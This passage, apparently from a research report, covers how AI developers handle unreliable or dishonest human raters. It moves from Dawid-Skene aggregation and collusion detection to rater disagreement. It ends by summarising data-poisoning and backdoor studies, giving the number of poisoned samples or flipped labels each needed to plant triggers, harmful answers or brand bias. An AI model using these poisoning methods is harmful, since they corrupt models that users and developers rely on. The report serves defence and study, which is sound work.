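Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. Their agreement falls to 50% if one of them flips a coin instead, and to 26% if one lies so often that only 10% of their answers are right.

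A developer can also estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Three raters give three agreement rates, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If the first two raters agree on 68% of items and each agrees with the third on 26%, the first two could have an accuracy of 0.8 and the third 0.1. But the same rates would appear if the first two had an accuracy of 0.2 and the third 0.9, so agreement alone can't show whether the third rater is the only liar or the only honest one. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that most raters are better than chance, or know one rater who is.

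### The Dawid-Skene model

Much of the later research builds on a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, one for each combination of right answer and given answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table holds the rater's chance of answering yes when the truth is yes and when the truth is no. It can therefore describe a lenient rater, who recognises good answers but also approves most bad ones. The model assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that, for a given right answer, raters make their mistakes independently.

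Neither the right answers nor the error rates are known at the start, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the answer to every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and count each rater's errors.
3. Use the error rates to guess the answers again, giving more say to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

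The guesses are probabilities, so an item that is 70% likely to be a yes counts as seven tenths of a yes when the method estimates error rates. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. Each round fits the ratings at least as well as the last, but a bad first guess can lead to a wrong final answer. If liars win most of the first votes, the method may end up classifying the honest raters as liars.

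Ibrahim and colleagues compare majority voting with Dawid-Skene on labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On 108 bird images, majority voting gave the wrong label 21% of the time and Dawid-Skene 12%. Dawid-Skene also reduced the error rate from 10% to 7% on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 35% to 30% on about 19,000 judgements of search results.

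### Why a consistent liar is informative

In the simplest version of the model, each rater has a single accuracy q, whatever the right answer is. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the best way to combine the votes is to give each rater the weight

ln(q / (1 − q))

An accuracy of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.39, an accuracy of 0.5 gives 0, and an accuracy of 0.1 gives −2.20.

Suppose three raters with these accuracies judge whether a piece of code is safe. The reliable rater answers "yes", while the coin flipper and the liar answer "no". The majority vote is therefore "no". In the weighted vote, the reliable rater adds 1.39 toward "yes" and the coin flipper adds nothing. The liar's "no" has a negative weight, so it adds 2.20 toward "yes". The total of about 3.6 corresponds to odds of 36 to 1 that the code is safe.

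A rater who guesses provides no information, but a consistent liar becomes more informative than an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.8 once the developer reverses the liar's answers. However, a liar who finds out about the reversal can start telling the truth, and the system will turn those true answers into false ones. Discarding the liar's ratings loses some information but avoids this risk.

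The same distinction affects methods for removing bad raters. In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone who labels at random, perhaps without looking at the item. They give each rater a score that is close to 0 for spammers and close to 1 for good raters. In the single-accuracy model, (2q − 1)² behaves this way, with a value of 0.36 for the reliable rater, 0 for the coin flipper and 0.64 for the liar. A developer who removed only low-scoring raters would therefore keep the liar. This is harmless if the next step reverses the liar's votes, but dangerous if the remaining ratings go straight into training.

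Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, built such a score into an algorithm that removes spammers step by step and estimates the labels from the remaining raters. The algorithm was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used considerably fewer raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates each rater's chance of giving the true answer and drops the lowest-ranked raters. This would also remove the liar, but such filtering can distort the range of answers in the data.

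### A simulation with many liars

These methods can work despite far more than one liar if the liars are consistent. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated yes-or-no questions with three kinds of rater. On average, ordinary raters were right 60% of the time, experts 85%, and adversaries, who deliberately gave the answer they thought was wrong, 15%. The pool contained 40 ordinary raters, 5 experts and up to 40 adversaries. Two methods that learned each rater's accuracy from past answers stayed accurate when adversaries made up around 35% of the pool, or about 24 adversaries.

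A simpler weighted vote, which weighted raters by how often they had agreed with the group's earlier decisions, did worst of all. It fell below plain majority voting when adversaries made up around 30% of the pool. The weights could never be negative, so the method could not reverse a liar's votes. Once adversaries began to win votes, agreeing with them also raised a rater's weight.

The two successful methods had advantages that a live feedback loop may lack. They could send questions to known experts, at five times the price, when the ordinary raters' answers left too much doubt. The simulated adversaries also tried to mislead on every question, whereas a real one may lie about only a few. Even with these advantages, the methods' results became more erratic as the number of adversaries grew.

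### Liars who work together

The independence assumption fails if raters coordinate. When ten accounts give the same false answer, the Dawid-Skene model counts it as ten separate pieces of evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy that groups raters whose answers are unusually similar, estimates one answer for each group, and combines those estimates.

Spectral methods can also find unreliable raters, by searching a table of agreements for the one pattern that explains most of it. In one version, the table shows how often raters gave the same label to each pair of items. The table's main eigenvector, which summarizes its strongest pattern, divides the items into two classes, and the method estimates each rater's accuracy from how well their labels match that division. This version needs every rater to label every item, which rarely happens. On the 800 questions about sentences, it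 got 49% wrong, compared with 10% for majority voting. A related method got 7% wrong by using the pattern only as a starting guess for Dawid-Skene.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses agreement rates between raters to find people who collude. Under the Dawid-Skene model, honest raters' agreement rates follow from their tables of error rates, so the agreement rates fit a fairly simple pattern that colluders tend to break. The method uses this pattern to divide the raters into two groups. The developer then treats as honest either the larger group or the group that contains one trusted rater.

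The tests of the method used 60 simulated raters and 5,000 items. When 30% of the raters colluded to give the same wrong answers on some items and answered the rest truthfully, the method identified them almost perfectly, and its final labels stayed accurate whatever share of the items they corrupted. With one trusted rater, it outperformed the other methods for most of the proportions of adversarial raters tested. But when the colluders also imitated honest mistakes and corrupted few items, it put all the raters into one group and detected no colluders.

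This method may have more trouble detecting a lone rogue rater than a large group of colluding raters. In tests that added simulated adversaries to real crowdsourcing data, accuracy sometimes dipped when only 10% of the raters were adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis suggest that the method has trouble separating groups of very unequal size. One rogue rater among thousands would be an extreme case.

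A developer who can't identify the liars can still limit their influence. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study experts who are equally well informed, except that up to k of them may report anything they like. They prove that if adversaries are a small enough share of the panel, the best protection against the worst case, under one common measure of error, is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With three raters and one possible liar, this leaves only the middle vote, which is the same as a majority vote. The rule needs no record of the raters' past answers, so it also works for new raters.

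### What redundancy costs

All the methods that compare raters need several people to judge the same item. Suppose one of 20 raters always lies and the other 19 are right 80% of the time. If one randomly chosen rater judges each item, 76% of the labels are right. A randomly chosen panel of three has a 15% chance of including the liar. The majority is right 90% of the time in panels without the liar, but only 64% of the time in panels with the liar, because both honest members have to be right. Overall, panels of three are right about 86% of the time, at three times the cost per item.

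| Raters per item | Right answers if all 20 are honest | Right answers if one always lies | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% | 1× |
| 3 | 90% | 86% | 3× |
| 5 | 94% | 91% | 5× |

Most of the improvement from panels of three comes from correcting honest mistakes. The liar lowers accuracy by about four points with single ratings and by almost as much with panels, because the liar then votes on three times as many items. Panels protect against the liar mainly because the liar no longer decides any item alone, which raises accuracy on the items the liar judges from zero to 64%.

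With a fixed number of ratings, a developer must choose between labeling more items and labeling each one more accurately. For example, a developer with 3,000 ratings can label 3,000 items once each with 76% accuracy, or 1,000 items three times each with 86% accuracy. Bai and colleagues chose to label more items.

The developer can collect fewer ratings by having several raters judge the same items only until it finds the liar. In this example, two honest raters agree on 68% of items, while an honest rater and the liar agree on 20%. Over 20 shared items, that means about 14 agreements compared with 4, which is usually enough to tell them apart. A rater who guesses is harder to spot, because they agree with honest raters half the time. Even after 100 shared items, about 3% of guessers would pass as honest, and about 3% of honest raters would look like guessers. Once the developer removes the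 liar, single ratings are right 80% of the time again, so panels are no longer needed.

### When no answer is simply right

Comparisons of chatbot answers are different because careful raters often disagree about which answer is better. The methods above can still be adapted. An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, called CrowdBT, adds a reliability number η for each rater:

P(this rater picks A) = η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A)

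With η at 1, this is the ordinary formula. At 0.5, the rater's choices carry no information, and at 0, the rater reverses every preference. The method estimates the reliability numbers and the rewards together, much as Dawid-Skene estimates error rates and answers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a faster way to fit this kind of model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reports that CrowdBT and a newer method stayed accurate as the researchers added spammers to two sets of comparisons, while the plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate.

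*Finding the Signal in the Spam* used comparisons of faces and of text passages. People's opinions of chatbot answers can be more divided, which makes a rater's reliability harder to measure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examine how much harder. They assume that a rater judges each item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Even a careful judgement is only one draw from the range of opinions in the population, so a disagreement with an expert proves little. The rater agrees with the expert at a rate of

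(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. If careful raters agree with the expert on 63% of comparisons, the rate that Bai and colleagues found between their researchers and crowdworkers, c is 0.26. The table shows how many comparisons the expert would then have to check to tell a bad rater from a careful one, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

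| Rater | Agreement with the expert | Comparisons to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on every item | 63% | – |
| Guesses on one item in five | 60% | about 3,800 |
| Guesses on every item | 50% | about 155 |
| Reverses every preference | 37% | about 40 |

A rater who reverses every preference is still easy to catch, but one who is careless some of the time is almost undetectable. A better test could give more weight to the clear cases, but Liu and colleagues calculate that even with the exact split of opinion on every item, a test would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater on three of the four public datasets they examined. If each rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would need experts to check hundreds of them per person. They point out that the company could simply hire those experts to do the rating instead.

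One proposed alternative is to show raters some of the same comparisons twice and check whether they give the same answer. Differences in taste don't matter, because each person is compared only with themselves. If careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time, a rater who guesses on one item in five repeats theirs 86% of the time. About 110 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two raters apart, instead of 3,800 checks by an expert.

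This test can only detect carelessness. A liar who always favours the same product will make the same choice twice and get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues say they are not assuming bad intentions. An inconsistent rater may also be sincere but undecided, and removing such raters can change the results a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

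A developer might not need any repeated or shared comparisons. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices and checking whether each rater tends to pick the higher-scoring option. A rater who shows no preference for it, or who tends to pick the lower-scoring one, may be a spammer. For chatbot answers, a reward model could supply the scores, even for answers that only one person has rated.

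### Gold questions and bonuses

Gold questions, whose right answers the developer already knows, test raters more directly, but they are harder to write for preferences than for facts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same team, sets two conditions for them. Careful people must agree on the answer, or a wrong choice wouldn't be evidence against the rater. The question must also look like all the others, or raters will concentrate only when they recognise a test.

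To find such questions, they ran a reward model over existing comparisons and picked those where it predicted the preferred answer with the highest confidence. On most of the six public datasets they used, the prediction matched the recorded choice in over 90% of the top tenth of comparisons by confidence. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred of these, after experts have checked them.

They tried a small version with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were tests, and earned a bonus of half the basic fee for getting both tests right. Half the participants saw tests that looked like ordinary comparisons. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added line that labeled them as attention checks and gave the answer to select.

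People who passed the disguised tests answered 92.2% of the other seven questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for people who failed. For the open attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the disguised tests separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better. But a gap of 11 points is less than one question out of seven, so failing the test is weak evidence about any one rater. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so these results don't show how well the tests predict someone's judgement in close cases.

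Gold questions only check whether a rater agrees with the opinions behind them. If a reward model has learned earlier raters' shared mistakes and is used to choose the gold questions, a rater who avoids those mistakes could fail. A rater who lies about only one subject passes as long as no gold question covers it.

The two papers also examine how to link pay to such tests. A fixed bonus for passing gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. If pay instead rises steadily with the measured quality of the work, the company gets closer to what it could achieve by watching every judgement. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, quadrupling the number of monitored items cuts the remaining loss by a factor of four when pay rises steadily, but only by a factor of about 2.3 with a fixed bonus. Either scheme can motivate someone who works for money, but a rater who wants to change the model may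 not care about the bonus, and many live loops rely on unpaid users.

### Training with reliability weights

Developers can also use reliability estimates during training, without removing any raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) presents RGPO, a method that combines Dawid-Skene with DPO and similar training methods. RGPO first estimates each rater's error rates and the most likely verdict on each comparison, which can be A, B or a tie. It then drops the ties and weights each remaining comparison according to how strongly the reliable raters agree. Among five equally reliable raters, a unanimous verdict gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-to-2 verdict gets 0.51.

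The team tested RGPO on two public datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,500 comparisons from 227 raters, and part of HelpSteer2, with about 11,800 comparisons. One test was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain came from the new verdicts rather than the weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%, although a different test showed a small improvement. Gains were often larger with SimPO, a method related to DPO that was more harmed by inconsistent ratings.

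These results show that reliability estimates can help with ordinary disagreement. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the team did not add any rogue raters. RGPO also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, and left the ties out of training. Some of these probably came from careless errors, but others may have come from sincere disagreement.

The data also shows why these methods are hard to use in a live loop. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each rating, so the team had to treat everyone's first rating as one person's, everyone's second as another's, and so on. MultiPref identifies its raters, but the lowest reliability scores mostly went to people who had rated very few items, because there was too little data to judge them. Most users of a public chatbot rate only a few answers, and nobody else sees the same conversation. The developer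 can still compare their votes with a reward model's predictions, but on a subject that only one user has rated, those predictions may rest largely on that user's own votes.

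## The view that an unusual rater is often not a faulty one

On this view, disagreement between raters is often useful information, though methods that compare raters treat it as a sign that someone is wrong. It can reveal a minority taste, a question with two good answers, instructions that people read in different ways, or a mistake by the majority. For example, many of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers liked answers with broken web links. A filter based on agreement would have penalized a crowdworker who marked those answers down.

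### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in October 2024) examined the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair of answers as split if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had a clear preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Raters clearly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

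To find out why, the researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table shows how often seven of them applied. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
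| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user, for example, asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Raters could reasonably prefer either answer, and any fault was in the request.

The researchers judged the causes of the disagreements themselves, and three of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. A difference in length between two answers also doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice. But errors played a part in at most a quarter of the pairs that raters disagreed on, so a developer who treats every dissenting rating as a mistake will usually be wrong.

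Asking raters to pick a winner can also create disagreement between people who would have accepted both answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each answer separately, with three people judging the three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority.

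That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that each answer reflects a different cultural view.

### How reward models treat split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The reward gap between the two answers was about as large when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair that divides raters evenly should end up with a gap near zero.

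The researchers then tested whether a small reward gap could help identify the split pairs, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority verdict made little difference, so keeping the dissenters' ratings was not enough to make the reward gap reflect their disagreement. Reward models that predicted both the average opinion and its spread did better, with little or no loss of accuracy, but their scores of 0.58 to 0.65 were still a weak signal.

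Training a policy on the ordinary rewards pushes it strongly towards one side of a question that divides people. Developers may not know that their data contains such questions. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the items with the most disagreement.

### What filters remove

Removing unusual raters would still make sense if most of them were careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tested whether they are, using three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged 350 items for harmful language, and 15% of the raters were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered survey questions about their work, and 19% were spammers.

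Most of the spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas Raykar and Yu's definition of a spammer assumes random answers. A filter based on agreement can easily miss someone who always gives the most common answer, because that person agrees with many others. Instead, the filters often removed people who sincerely disagreed.

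On the harmful-language data, two of the filters helped somewhat when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2–4% of raters. On the survey data, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings generally moved away from those of the genuine raters. These results come from only two datasets, and the original spam checks may have mislabeled some raters.

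### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption behind the debate so far, that a rating expresses a preference. They argue that developers should check this first, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, they found 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100.

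The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases nobody could plausibly have had a real preference. In another 14, there were good reasons for both a high and a low score, and the rater may have thought of different ones each time. They had picked these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the numbers don't show how common such ratings are.

To study the consequences, they turned to a dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. None of these raters saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts by type of harm, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated for each rater and each type

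inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within that type / average variance within random groups of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores for, say, privacy vary about as much as scores picked at random. A ratio of 0.5 means that their variance is half that of randomly picked scores.

The paper's summary reports that filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points. Its appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

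To reach the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%, is probably where the headline figure comes from.

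Even the smaller effects matter. Inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores, so their errors don't cancel out, and a model trained on everyone's ratings would learn to be more permissive. That is a reason to filter out these raters, but filtering would also change the model's values by making it more cautious, even though it looks like quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to a better reward model.

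The measure may also penalise careful raters. The prompts in *PluriHarms* range from harmless to clearly harmful, and a rater who distinguishes between two privacy questions will have more varied scores than one who treats every privacy question as dangerous. The dataset also concentrates on borderline prompts, where a small shift in ratings can easily reverse a verdict, so filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in ordinary data.

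Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied smoothly from rater to rater, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so there is no obvious cutoff for calling a rater faulty. They also could not predict inconsistency from people's age, education, politics or personality.

### A sincere rater can still do harm

Even when every annotator is honest, a model may learn one person's habits as general rules if that person supplies much of the data.

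Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* how this can happen with people who write training examples. One dataset they studied, OpenBookQA, contained about 5,500 science questions from 84 people, and the most productive writer had supplied 24% of them. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, and tested it on questions by people whose work was not in the training data. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than in an ordinary test with the same number of questions.

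Those questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers held out one productive writer's questions at a time, then moved 10–30% of them into the training data. Accuracy on the rest quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had needed examples of that person's writing, even though nobody had tried to mislead it.

The effect almost disappeared in MNLI, a dataset of about 400,000 examples from 380 people, even though one person had written nearly 10% of the examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was less sensitive to individuals because the dataset was large and the work was spread more evenly. The workers in their study wrote the text themselves, which gave them more influence than a rater has when choosing between a model's answers.

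The risk is greater when a few people do most of the rating, as in Bai and colleagues' project. A busy rater who sincerely prefers long answers can apply that preference to every subject, while a rater who lies about one subject affects only that subject. Checks for carelessness won't catch the sincere rater. Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on examples from people who did not contribute to its training data. For a reward model, that would mean comparing its predictions with the choices of new raters.

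### Telling a dissenter from a liar

A dissenter and a liar can make identical choices, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. The simplest way to get it is to repeat a comparison. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. They often disagreed with each other about meaning, but when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, no score changed by more than one point. People can therefore disagree consistently, and a repeat test will not flag those who do.

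Other honest raters would also fail a test of whether they repeat their own scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68, far higher than in the first round. The raters seem to have moved towards a shared understanding of the task, which would have looked like unreliability on a repeat test.

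A repeat test misses consistent liars, and it also can't reveal unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent, and the remedy is then to rewrite the instructions rather than remove either of them.

The test is simple but rarely used. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported measuring whether raters agreed with themselves.

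Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people judged how one sentence relates to another, explained each judgement and later reviewed the explanations. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it rejected every reason they had given for it. This separates mistakes from considered minority views, but a dishonest rater can approve their own reasons.

The other raters could review the reasons too, but a plausible reason is easy to produce. *EVADE* (2025) cites work in which a language model wrote explanations for labels that people had chosen, and these explanations were about as useful as human ones for estimating the range of people's judgements. A dishonest rater could use a model in the same way to justify false ratings.

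Even honest people can give reasons for choices they never made. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and explain their choices, but sometimes secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of a real preference.

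The third approach is to check whether other people share the unusual view. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that estimates a separate answer for each group of raters and measures each rater's reliability against their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, the method recovered most of the minority's answers. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene increasingly missed those answers as the two groups disagreed on more items.

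The method assumes that all attentive people in a group would give the same answer, so a sincere person who disagrees with their own group looks unreliable. A liar with enough accounts could also pass as a community with its own taste. The method therefore works worst when one person is pulling the model in an unusual direction for unknown reasons, which is the most important case here.

It also depends on choosing the right groups, and demographic groups may be poor guides. In *PluriHarms*, raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. They could explain only a limited share, because most of the variation came from differences between prompts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support.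 It compared three language models' labels for toxic, offensive or polite text with people's labels. A person's gender, race or education had little effect on how often the models agreed with them. How much people disagreed about the text mattered far more. Developers could instead group raters by their past choices, but a dishonest rater can control those too.

### The case for filtering anyway

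Supporters of filtering can accept that much disagreement is sincere and still object to keeping all of it. Ivey and colleagues argue that training on every label gives too much weight to mistakes and hostile ratings. Models trained on real data filtered with their method made more accurate predictions than models trained on data filtered with older methods. They see filtering within groups as a way to remove noise without removing minority views.

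Excluding a rating that reflects no preference doesn't suppress anyone's view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping such ratings or giving them less weight, and keeping stable preferences even when they are unusual. To tell the two apart, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A reliable estimate of a rater's consistency would need at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is realistic for a contractor but not for someone who presses a thumbs-up button twice a month.

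The two sides are closest to agreeing on how to filter raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* accepts removing a small number of raters, and recommends looking beyond their labels to evidence such as how long they spend on each item and how they answer gold questions. Because these checks measure effort rather than opinion, they should keep a careful rater who disagrees with the others, but they would also miss a dishonest rater who takes the time to read.

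## Does the number of bad ratings matter, or their share?

If the damage depends on the share of bad ratings, a developer can protect a model by collecting more honest ones. A hundred bad ratings that do harm among 2,000 would have a negligible effect among two million. But if the damage depends on their number, the same hundred are just as dangerous in the larger dataset, and having more users doesn't protect a chatbot. The experiments so far seem to support both answers. Rando and Tramèr's attack changed the policy only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, while Hillel and colleagues changed a model's multiple-choice answers with 100 bad ratings among 10,000 clean ones.

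### Evidence for a fixed number

The strongest evidence that the number matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues published in October 2025. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish to the training text. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the attack worked equally well.

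Fine-tuning, which uses far less data, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when its input contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other curves could also fit.

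Souly and colleagues studied an attacker who writes the answers that the model learns to reproduce, not one who rates answers. Writing them gives the attacker far more control. All their attacks also used triggers, and how many answers the attacker needed depended on the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16.

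Another of their experiments shows why the extra clean data gave so little protection. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except those containing a trigger. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless requests, so making the dataset larger only added more of those. Poisoned examples still made up half of the examples about harmful requests and all of the examples with the trigger.

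Clean data that contradicted the unwanted behaviour was far more effective. Souly and colleagues poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 90 or 180 examples among 10,000, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these pairs reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. It may also have helped that they came after the poisoned examples, because the Llama backdoor also faded almost completely when a long run of harmless examples followed the poisoned ones.

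Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got a 19th-century name that is no longer used. When a prompt mentioned Michael, the trained model answered general questions like someone from the 19th century only 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, the rate rose to 72%.

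This probably happened because the clean examples gave the model a contrast. With only the poisoned examples, the model could have linked the old-fashioned style to either the name Michael or questions about birds. The clean examples showed that Michael made the difference. This effect needs a trigger, a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues also used written examples instead of ratings, but their result shows that a developer can't assume more honest data always weakens a hidden trigger.

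### Doses in experiments with ratings

Six studies have measured how many comparisons an attacker needs to change or add, with very different goals:

- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped labels to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce. They called their method RankPoison.
- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to raise or lower the reward of particular outcomes.
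- Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons in which the winning answer praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees.
- Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, flipped labels to make models give harmful answers, either always or only after a trigger.
- Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, tried to achieve RankPoison's effect with fewer flips.
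- *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* searched for the smallest set of flips that would produce a chosen policy in a simplified version of DPO.

| Study | Target | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers, with a reward model and PPO | About 16,500 flips (5%) | Longer answers than the clean model on 73% of prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Higher or lower reward for chosen outcomes | 0.3% of labels in chatbot data, often 1–10% elsewhere | Close to 100% success |
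| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a named target | 3,500 added comparisons (1%) | Reward model prefers the attacker's answer to the original favourite in 90% of pairs, up from 65% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | The same, in a smaller dataset | 2,000 added comparisons (4.6%) | 88% of pairs, up from 22% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger, with DPO | 212 selected flips (0.5%) | Similar to about 1,700 random flips (4%) |
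| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger, with DPO | About 10,600 selected flips (25%) | Similar to about 21,300 random flips (50%) |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Longer answers, with DPO | 3,200–3,400 flips (4.3–4.6%) | Answers 29–40% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues | The same, in a larger dataset | 5,600–6,400 flips (3.5–4.0%) | Answers 27–127% longer |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | A chosen policy in a simplified model | 7 flips in 50 (14%) or 10 in 401 (2.5%) | Policy close to the target |

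The last row is weak evidence of how many flips a real attacker would need. The researchers first picked 7 or 10 comparisons to flip, worked out what policy the flips would produce, and then tested whether their algorithms could find those comparisons.

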